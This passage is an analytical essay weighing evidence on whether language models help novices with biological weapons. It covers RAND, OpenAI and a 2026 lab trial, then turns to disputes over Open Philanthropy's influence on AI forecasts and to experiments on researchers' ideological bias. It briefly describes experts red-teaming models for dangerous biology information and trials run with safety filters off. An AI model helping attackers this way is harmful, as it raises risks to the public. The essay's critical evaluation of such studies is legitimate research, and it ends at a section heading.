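1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, and the company concluded that AI without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It called the effect small but growing. Anthropic didn't publish the data, so readers couldn't tell how it had made the comparison. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave examples of what testers had got the model to do, but didn't compare them with what someone could do using the internet alone. A 2023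 overview by Jonas Sandbrink described ways AI might help attackers, but left open whether AI was any better than a search engine.

The one remaining experiment was by Soice and colleagues (2023), who had asked three groups of students without scientific training to question chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, but no group tried the same exercise with a search engine. The policy paper cited this experiment twice. Sandbrink cited it too, as did the organisers of a biosecurity meeting, whose statement was also in the policy paper's footnotes. A reader counting footnotes would have seen several sources that all relied on the same experiment.

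1a3orn concluded that, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, nothing in this chain could have shown that open models were safe. This is slightly too strong, because it would have been reassuring if the chatbots had failed to answer. But their success was weak evidence of danger. Suppose chatbots would pass such a test 95 per cent of the time if they gave attackers a real advantage over using search engines, and 80 per cent of the time if they gave none. Passing then multiplies the odds of a real advantage by only about 1.2.

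The audit also found that Open Philanthropy had funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sandbrink, the think-tank behind the meeting, and the employer of two of the experiment's authors. 1a3orn suggested that the funder had either supported badly designed studies in good faith or got the footnotes it wanted, or that the truth might lie in between. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute that housed an opposing paper's author. That paper argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

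### What the critics of the audit said

The policy paper was mostly about future models. 1a3orn described it as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, but commenters pointed out that its authors asked developers to assess a model's risks and withhold its weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. In a footnote, the authors said they were not claiming that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the distinction deserved more attention, but noted that the authors also called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. If the argument depends on future models, an experiment with 2023 chatbots provides little evidence for either side.

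A researcher who had worked on a later experiment, which also lacked a search-engine group, granted in the discussion that such a group would have made the work more rigorous, and that the results did not show current open models increasing the risk. But the researcher argued that a capable model works like a cheap expert tutor, and that anyone confident that AI won't help with biological weapons should say whether they would also bet on it having no effect on drug research. This is a good challenge to someone who thinks AI will never help, but it doesn't show how much AI will help or whether attackers lack tutoring.

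Another commenter, who worked in biosecurity, said that people in the field hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. If so, an audit of public citations will understate their reasons for worry. 1a3orn answered that organisations seeking new laws based on secret evidence should be above reproach in the reasoning they do show, and should pay informed opponents to work with them. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, just as they cannot check the pages Anthropic removed from METR's report. The commenter admitted that a researcher who had misunderstood a secret example would still be wrong, and secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch.

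The audit had its own selection problem because it covered only one topic in one paper. 1a3orn treated that paper as representative partly because people in AI policy had praised it, but all four people cited as praising it were its coauthors. The blogger's belief that a novice could easily find most of the alarming information online was based on a few searches by someone who already knew what to look for. A fair auditor would check papers that play down the risk just as closely.

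Even so, several critics, including some who worked in the field, agreed with the central finding that the cited experiments did not show AI to be more useful than the internet.

### Comparisons with the internet

A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a November 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentioned that the research organisation RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already writing up an experiment that made the missing comparison. The criticism therefore can't have prompted the experiment. RAND published a study of this design in January 2024.

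Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and each write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale and rated none of them satisfactory. The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily produce.

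Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of these models as assistants. Twelve teams are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Their published scores give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, and 0.8 points would be a sizeable gain on an average of 3.5. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The result is therefore weaker evidence about open models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

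OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a few days later. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered research questions in sessions of up to five hours. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but very large effects.

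RAND interpreted its non-significant result as no increase in risk. OpenAI interpreted its own as "at most a mild uplift" and thought GPT-4 might help experts find information. OpenAI's interpretation was the more worrying one, even though it sold the product. But its averages did point towards an uplift, and the biologists in its study had used a model without refusals, so the two interpretations need not reflect different motives.

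OpenAI ran its study itself. RAND has received money from Open Philanthropy, the funder that the audit criticised. Open Philanthropy recommended a $14 million gift, which RAND's president assigned to biosecurity. The grant notice does not connect the gift with RAND's study, and the report would have been of little use to a funder that wanted only alarming findings to cite.

Readers worried about the risk helped publicize these results. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the Effective Altruism Forum had earlier passed on claims that AI increased the danger, and thought it important to "boost this negative result". A LessWrong post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* overstated the evidence, since OpenAI had found a small effect that it couldn't distinguish from chance. The error made AI look less dangerous, which is the opposite of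 the bias that critics attribute to the forum. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) cautioned that neither study should be considered conclusive. That is right because both studies were small, and the same caution would apply if they had found that AI helped.

### A trial in the laboratory

RAND and OpenAI tested plans and written answers, but an attacker would also need practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without instruction on five tasks that used harmless materials to simulate parts of work with viruses.

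Hong and colleagues gave a random half of the participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers had registered the design before the trial began, and their main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

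So few people succeeded that the main result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without.

A separate group of experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Both forecasts were too high, by about 22 and 5 percentage points respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but this group overestimated both how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory and how well they would do without it. The trial was too imprecise to rule out the ratio the group had predicted between the two rates, 2.25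 to 1.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, though the estimated probability of a benefit was about 86 per cent. For the sequence of three core tasks, the model's estimate was only 1.32, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for each task and claim a nearly threefold effect.

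Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. The people without AI had the higher opinion of it, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much AI would help an attacker. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI companies), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. An AI company might welcome a finding of no effect, and a biosecurity funder might find an alarming result more useful, but the board let the researchers publish within six months of the last session. Hong and colleagues thank Nikola Jurkovic, among others, for help with the design.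 Jurkovic co-wrote the AI 2027 timeline model and had predicted very rapid progress.

### Two ways to quote one trial

The trial's abstract is easy to quote selectively. A sceptic can quote the finding that AI "did not substantially increase" the number of novices who completed complex procedures, while a worried writer can quote "a modest performance benefit" from the end of the same sentence. Either could also find supporting numbers.

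| Result | With AI | Without AI | More useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% | Sceptics |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Worried writers |
| Succeeded at growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | Worried writers |
| Stages of the work that a larger share of this group reached | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Worried writers |

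Every figure in the table is accurate, but the first and third are especially misleading when cited alone. The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent is one person, which is not proof that AI made people worse. The 17-point gap in the third row is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested four tasks separately. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in ten.

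Hong and colleagues put the main result first in their abstract and labelled the combined estimate as a later analysis. A writer quoting the trial briefly but fairly would also start with the main result, report that few people succeeded in either group, and add the combined estimate of 1.42 with its interval, labelled as a later analysis. To test whether writers quote the trial selectively, an investigator could collect every article that cites it, hide the authors' names, and have readers record which of these elements each article includes. If worried and sceptical writers each left out mainly the elements that weakened their own case, both groups would be quoting selectively. If they left out the same elements, lack of space would be a better explanation.

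Anyone quoting the study should also give the date of the models. Participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Models can also gain new ways of helping. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that AI agents will soon run specialised biological software for users and explain the results.

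Sceptics therefore can't use the trial to show that the models of late 2026 are harmless, but worried writers also can't assume that better models have overturned its result. By mid-2025, leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biology, yet they did not clearly help beginners finish the work. Higher scores since then are weak evidence that beginners would now do better, and only another trial could show whether they would.

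### Looking for missing studies

Even if everyone quoted the published studies fairly, those studies could be a biased selection, because some results may be more likely to be published than others. Medical researchers often look for this publication bias with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides at the bottom. If researchers have not published small studies with disappointing results, one bottom corner will be emptier than the other.

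A funnel plot needs many points, at least ten by a common rule of thumb. On AI and biology there are only three sizable public comparisons, by RAND, OpenAI and Hong and colleagues, plus a few laboratory pilots with ten or fewer participants. Even if the largest study were exactly right, the other two would fall on the same side of it half the time by chance. The three also measured different things (the feasibility of plans, the accuracy of answers and success at laboratory tasks), so their results shouldn't be plotted on one scale. A lopsided funnel can also have causes other than bias, such as small studies giving their participants more training.

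Investigators can also compare the studies researchers registered in advance with those they published. If twenty teams register trials and only twelve report results within a few years, investigators can ask the other eight what they found. The 2026 trial passes this check, and RAND's study passes a looser version, since a forum comment had mentioned such an experiment before any results were out. But this method cannot detect unpublished studies that nobody announced. AsPredicted, the website where Hong and colleagues registered their trial, allows researchers to keep a registration private, and AI companies can test their own models without registering anything.

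In most fields, the missing studies are likely to be the ones that found no effect. Here, studies that found a large effect may also be missing, because a researcher who discovered that AI greatly helped beginners might decide, or be told by an advisory board, that publishing the details was too dangerous. We would expect three published studies without a significant main result if AI had little effect, but we might also see them if the field published its reassuring results and kept the alarming ones secret. A registry could help separate these explanations if it recorded that each study had taken place and whether AI had helped, without revealing how.

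## Open Philanthropy, a funder accused of bias in both directions

The blogger who audited the evidence on AI and biological weapons found that Open Philanthropy had funded several of the organisations and researchers who produced it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI, and its own employees have published influential forecasts. A funder this large could distort the field by choosing whose work continues, even if every forecaster were honest.

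### Money for alarm or for complacency

Some critics say Open Philanthropy's funding made researchers more alarmed about AI. Several AI researchers suspected that the money had influenced the AI Impacts survey, and the audit's author wondered whether the funder had got the footnotes it wanted. Grantees do have an incentive to report danger, since finding little might reduce their chances of another grant. But the critics' main evidence is that Open Philanthropy funded people who were worried about AI, which would also be true if it had chosen people who were already worried and had not changed their views.

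Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, makes the opposite charge. He believes that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it expected AI too late and underestimated its danger, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". He recalls employees telling him that two reports represented the funder's outlook. Ajeya Cotra's report put the median arrival of transformative AI about 30 years away, and Joseph Carlsmith's put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. The employees said that views like these would decide whether Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got money, so he has a stake in the dispute.

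Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of ruin had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and said that tolerance of internal dissent would not count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher from a centre that Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that the funder's views in 2020 were roughly as Yudkowsky described. But the researcher thought those views had little effect on technical grants, because people prefer to fund work that would help if AI came soon and was dangerous. An Open Philanthropy employee had once refused to tell the centre what the funder believed, for fear that grantees would change their views to match.

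Another reply came from the person who oversaw the funder's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, evidently its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He said he had spent significant time asking what to fund if AI were ten, five or three years away. *AI Timelines*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, gives transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036 and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060. He now puts the chance above 50 per cent by about 2031. He accepts that his earlier timelines might count as bad, but argues that a 10 per cent chance was already enough reason to act urgently.

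These are recollections by people whose reputations are at stake, but a document from 2016 supports them. In it, Karnofsky wrote that AI would not have been such a high priority for the funder if he had thought it had less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants on AI governance, comes closer to what Yudkowsky asked for. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he dates his very pessimistic view of superintelligence to 2010, but stresses that the organisation has no single view.

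Toby Ord answered Yudkowsky with figures from a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight participants separately plotted their forecasts for artificial general intelligence. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034. This range contradicts the claim that Oxford's effective altruists shared a 30-year timeline.

One commenter on LessWrong described a private talk in 2018 at which about two people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that openness would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the account is accurate, the speakers strategically made AI seem further away than they thought it was, whereas critics of alarm allege that such people make it seem closer. Nobody can check the account, because the event was confidential.

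### Two reports and their revisions

Cotra, who now works at METR, was at Open Philanthropy when she wrote her 2020 report. It defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how much computation someone could afford each year. Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by a given year was the share of her estimates of the training computation that someone could afford by then.

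Her estimates of the computation needed came from six comparisons, mostly with biology. The one based on what a human brain computes while growing up gave a median of about 10²⁸ operations, and the one based on the whole of animal evolution gave about 10⁴¹. Because this range is so wide, the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each comparison gets. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median was 2050 in her best guess, 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs to ones he found more plausible and getting about 2030. Yudkowsky objects that a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 merely disguises an intuition. Kokotajlo replies that working through the model changed his intuitions.

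Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. His figures were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which a forecaster makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many uncertain steps. Raising each of the first five figures by ten points gives 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives less than 2 per cent. This sensitivity doesn't show whether Carlsmith's figures were too high or too low.

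Carlsmith and Cotra both became more worried before ChatGPT appeared. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported Cotra's new median that August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Neither revision fits the idea that Open Philanthropy had paid for the most alarming figure available, since both authors had started with less alarming ones. Yudkowsky can say that their first estimates were not alarming enough, but two revisions that may share a cause are too few to show that either author was slow to update.

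Another employee, Tom Davidson, argued that Cotra had left out AI's help in developing better AI. His report appeared two months after ChatGPT, when short timelines had become more respectable. Someone who worked on it says the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was almost finished before ChatGPT's release, so the funder probably hadn't commissioned it in response to that change.

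We can't yet say the 2020 forecasts were wrong. Matthew Barnett still finds a median of about 2050 reasonable under Cotra's demanding definition. Yudkowsky's record is also open to criticism. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that he made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. One LessWrong commenter inferred from his bet with Bryan Caplan and a 2022 tweet that he expected AI to be able to kill everyone by about 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky replies that his main message was that nobody knew.

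### Paying for lower estimates

Open Philanthropy also commissioned superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, and their median estimate of catastrophe by 2070 was about 1 per cent. A funder that wanted only alarming figures would have had little reason to commission this review. Yudkowsky suspects that hired forecasters can sense which kind of disagreement a funder would welcome, and that Open Philanthropy welcomed hearing that AI was further away and safer.

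A LessWrong commenter tested this suspicion against forecasts of spending. Cotra's report predicted that someone would spend $1 billion training a single AI system by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Forecasters trying to please the funder should have come closer to its published view. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards thinking the superforecasters were honestly wrong.

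The spending forecasts seem to come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded. That makes them a weaker test of paid forecasters, but it shows that superforecasters gave low numbers without the funder's money.

According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's future research in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended. In 2023, it also awarded a $75,000 prize for the tournament report, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

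This is good evidence against the simple claim that the money bought only alarming forecasts. It would be stronger if the funder had renewed a grant after an unwelcome result, but the funder made the large commitment before the report came out and may not have known its findings. The prize came afterwards but was small. The institute has since carried out research that Coefficient Giving commissioned, so the low estimates evidently did not end the relationship.

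### The contest

Yudkowsky's most specific accusation is that Open Philanthropy predictably gave all the money in its 2023 contest to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. Under the published rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023), entrants could address either the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous employees whose own estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and from about 5 to 50 per cent on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, in either direction, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts.

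Six of the 135 entries shared $225,000:

| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is less than 1 per cent likely to fake good goals by default |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events can supply a starting probability of an AI takeover |
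| Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| Bates | $25,000 | Uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe changes the overall picture of risk |

The first essay argues that people who expected AI to make them rich or kill them would save less, which would push up interest rates. Rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither. Bates distinguishes between an average and a typical case. Suppose catastrophe needs six independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent. The average probability of catastrophe is then 1.6 per cent, but the median is 0.07 per cent, because a few dangerous combinations account for most of the risk. Someone asked for a single probability should still give the average.

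Yudkowsky's description fits most of the winners. Cohen's essay concerns only one way of building AI, so it is compatible with high overall risk, and a starting probability like Freitas-Groff's could be high or low. But none of the titles states that AI is more dangerous or closer than the judges thought.

If strong new essays were equally likely to be worried or sceptical, all six winners would be sceptical in only one contest in 64. But the contest asked for new considerations, and the judges already knew the worried arguments well. If four in five of the strong new essays were sceptical, all six winners would be sceptical about a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky says the outcome was obvious in advance, but he wrote this two years after the winners were announced. Schukraft says that the judges sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel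 could reasonably have chosen differently.

Examining the losing essays as well would give better evidence than examining the winners alone. Open Philanthropy encouraged entrants to post their essays online, so an investigator could collect those still available, hide the names and ask both worried and sceptical readers to grade them. If essays expressing worry about AI consistently lost to sceptical essays of equal quality, Yudkowsky would have a much stronger case.

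### Screening forecasters at Epoch AI

In April 2025, Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy had funded, to found Mechanize, the company that wants to automate human work. Some safety advocates felt that money meant to make AI safer had helped launch a company that would speed up AI development. They said funders and forecasting groups should have screened people's views more carefully. Barnett and colleagues later wrote that critics had told them their work would destroy the world.

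Epoch AI wanted staff with different views to guard against bias, but people who expect little danger from AI have less reason to avoid building it. One compromise would let employees hold any view on timelines and risk but ask them to accept a norm against founding companies that accelerate AI. This is less restrictive than screening them for their beliefs, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only one in a thousand might still consider acceleration reckless.

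The norm would still change who did the forecasting. Suppose half of the qualified applicants put the risk at 20 per cent and half at 1 per cent, and that 90 per cent of the first group but only 30 per cent of the second would accept the norm. Three-quarters of those who accepted would be from the more worried group, and the average estimate would be about 15 per cent instead of 10.5. The organisation would have created the selection effect that critics allege. Its forecasts would also become less useful to worried people, because sceptics could reasonably discount agreement among staff chosen partly for their concern.

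A funder may still have good reason not to pay for work it thinks will cause harm. It could reduce the damage to forecasting by funding separate groups with different rules and publishing what each required of its staff. Epoch AI employed the three founders, so the funder's money did reach people who rejected the usual arguments for catastrophe, at least before the dispute.

### How both charges could be true

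A funder that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent will seem alarmist to someone who puts it at 1 per cent and complacent to someone who puts it at 90 per cent. Both would complain whether or not the funder influenced anyone, so accusations from both sides are not evidence of neutrality.

Both accusations could be right. Suppose a funder whose own estimate is 10 per cent leads one grantee to lower her published estimate from 40 to 25 per cent and another to raise his from 1 to 4. A sceptic could cite the second change as evidence that the funding encouraged alarm, and Yudkowsky could cite the first as evidence of the opposite bias. The funder would have moved both estimates towards its own. Different programmes could also have different biases, for example if one on biological weapons rewarded alarm and an essay contest rewarded scepticism.

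The funder could also have a bias unrelated to either charge. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claims that Moskovitz began to worry more about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that grants then had to be obviously safe for his reputation. Such a rule might exclude strange or politically awkward work regardless of its conclusions about AI. The podcast's hosts call the episode one-sided and include a written response from Open Philanthropy.

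The funder's beliefs could affect grants through its grantmaking process. In *Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, Karnofsky explains that Open Philanthropy designed this process to put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

### Measuring a funder's influence

An investigator could look for influence by making three comparisons.

| Comparison | Result that would suggest influence | Public data |
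|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before and after a grant | Grantees move towards the funder's view more than similar people without grants | Many grants and some dated forecasts |
| Applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost | Their views are similar when they apply but differ later | The winners only |
| Grants after welcome and unwelcome results | The funder renews fewer grants after unwelcome results of equal quality | Grants and published results, but not refused requests |

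The before-and-after comparison needs a group without grants because almost everyone's timelines shortened in these years. If grantees' average estimate of catastrophe rose from 10 to 20 per cent while that of similar researchers without grants rose from 10 to 18, the grants would explain only about two points of the change. Near the funder's cut-off, winning depends partly on luck, so comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would help separate the effect of the money from the funder's choice of people. For renewals, outsiders would have to judge the quality of the work without knowing its conclusions. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as an unwelcome result, because the two groups of critics disagree about what the funder wanted to hear.

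The public record has too little detail to test most of this. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a grant notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gives the date, amount, purpose and winners' names, but nothing about the losing entries. Even payments can be hard to find. A LessWrong commenter searched Open Philanthropy's past AI grants for one that had funded a researcher's AI forecasts and found no likely match. The researcher replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for them, probably by paying the forecasting company Hypermind directly.

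## Experiments that measured ideological bias in other fields

Outsiders can rarely control what AI forecasters see or find out what they believed beforehand. Researchers in economics and sociology have done both with experts in their own fields. In a cruder exercise in 1976, the US government gave its evidence about Soviet forces to people who thought its own analysts were too complacent.

### Switching the author's name

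Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with statements by prominent economists. The researchers kept the wording of each statement the same but randomly varied the name shown with it, without telling participants. Some participants saw a mainstream economist's name, others saw a less mainstream name associated with a different ideology, and the rest saw no name.

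When researchers replaced a mainstream name with a less mainstream one, agreement with the statement fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 40th percentile. Agreement also fell when they only removed the mainstream name, so at least part of the effect came from the prestige of mainstream economists rather than hostility to their rivals. Yet 82 per cent of participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content, according to Javdani and Chang's summary, quoted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

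But an author's name can be legitimate evidence. Someone who can't check a claim about bank failures has good reason to trust a banking specialist over a stranger. Javdani and Chang looked for signs that participants were using names this way. If they were, removing the author's name should have made them less confident in their ratings, and specialists in the subject should have relied on names less than other economists did. The study found neither pattern, and the effect of changing the name differed substantially between economists with different politics.

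The comparison with specialists is good evidence against the innocent explanation, because specialists could judge the content for themselves. The political difference is weaker evidence, because economists on the left and right may sincerely disagree about whose work is reliable, in which case the same name should affect them differently. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to ask participants beforehand how much they trusted each economist.

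A version for AI would show researchers and policy staff real claims about AI, each attributed at random to a worried forecaster, a sceptical one or nobody. Participants would first rate each forecaster's reliability. The experiment would measure whether changing the name changed their agreement more than those ratings could justify, and whether this happened equally among worried and sceptical participants.

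It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment. Severin Field's survey of AI researchers randomly varied what participants read, but he gave them different passages rather than the same passage under different names.

Other experiments have changed a study's conclusion instead of its author. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes one in which Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The two versions of the manuscript differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In a similar Norwegian experiment, researchers thought a fictitious study was better designed when its conclusion suited left-liberal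 views. Anyone who tried this with an AI study would also need to ask reviewers what result they had expected, to separate bias from honest prior beliefs.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Experts might also let their politics affect their analysis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. They gave every team figures on immigration and the same international survey, which covered 31 countries in up to five of the years between 1985 and 2016.

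The teams began by reproducing part of a well-known study that had found no effect. They then designed their own tests and submitted their plans before running any of the tests. Everyone who finished became a co-author of the final paper whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to be published.

Seventy-one teams produced numerical estimates from 1,253 statistical models. Just over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, meaning that immigration appeared to reduce support, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for different measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

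Breznau and colleagues then examined 107 features of the models and teams, including the researchers' expertise and attitudes to immigration, to explain why the estimates varied. These features left 95.2 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the researchers' own characteristics accounted for at most 1.2 per cent. Honest people can evidently reach opposite conclusions from the same data for reasons that have little measurable connection with their politics. If a worried and a sceptical forecaster infer different trends from METR's results, their disagreement is therefore weak evidence that either is biased.

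Part of the spread in results may have come from an imprecise question. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) pointed out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the survey asked about six areas of policy, from pensions to housing, and the teams could measure immigration in more than one way. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2021) had made a similar complaint about an earlier project in which 29 teams investigated whether football referees treated darker-skinned players more harshly. Its reanalysis of that project's data, using a precisely defined question, produced results that varied only within a narrow range.

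Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence, and the situation is common in AI forecasting too. The AI Impacts respondents gave dates decades apart for two milestones that sounded almost the same.

### The teams' politics reconsidered

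Breznau later reached a different conclusion about his own experiment when he and the economist George Borjas reanalysed it. Before seeing any data, the participating researchers had answered a question about whether their country should relax its immigration laws or make them tougher, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Borjas and Breznau used these answers to class a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if any member chose 1 or 2 (nobody chose 0).

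| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate, before adjustments | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Average score from other participants for the quality of the method | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

Positive estimates mean that immigration increases support for social policies. The gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.033 before adjustments. It was 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. A difference of 0.085 would move an estimate from the 16th percentile to the 63rd. That is a large effect if it is real, but the interval also includes small effects.

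Combinations of five choices about method accounted for 0.058 of the 0.085 gap, or about two-thirds. The teams chose whether to combine the survey's questions into a single measure of support, and whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year. They also chose whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years, whether to include every available country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. No single choice mattered much, but certain combinations tended to produce high or low estimates. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

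Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis missed the effect because it controlled for the teams' methods. If politics influences results through the choice of method, comparing only teams that used the same method will hide that influence. Someone studying AI forecasts could make the same mistake. If worried forecasters tended to choose accelerating curves, comparing only forecasters who had chosen the same curve would make the worried and sceptical groups look more alike than they were.

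Other participants scored each method without knowing who had proposed it or what results it had produced, and they gave the moderate teams the highest marks. The more political teams may have used worse methods, or just less conventional ones. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional method could be closer to the truth.

These experiments also don't show whether anyone deliberately looked for a welcome answer. Researchers might have stopped looking once they found a result that made sense to them. This is plausible because, in a randomised experiment, applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation were almost 20 per cent more likely to notice a simple coding error when it gave them an unexpected result. Errors that go unnoticed will therefore tend to support what people already believed.

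### The dispute over four teams

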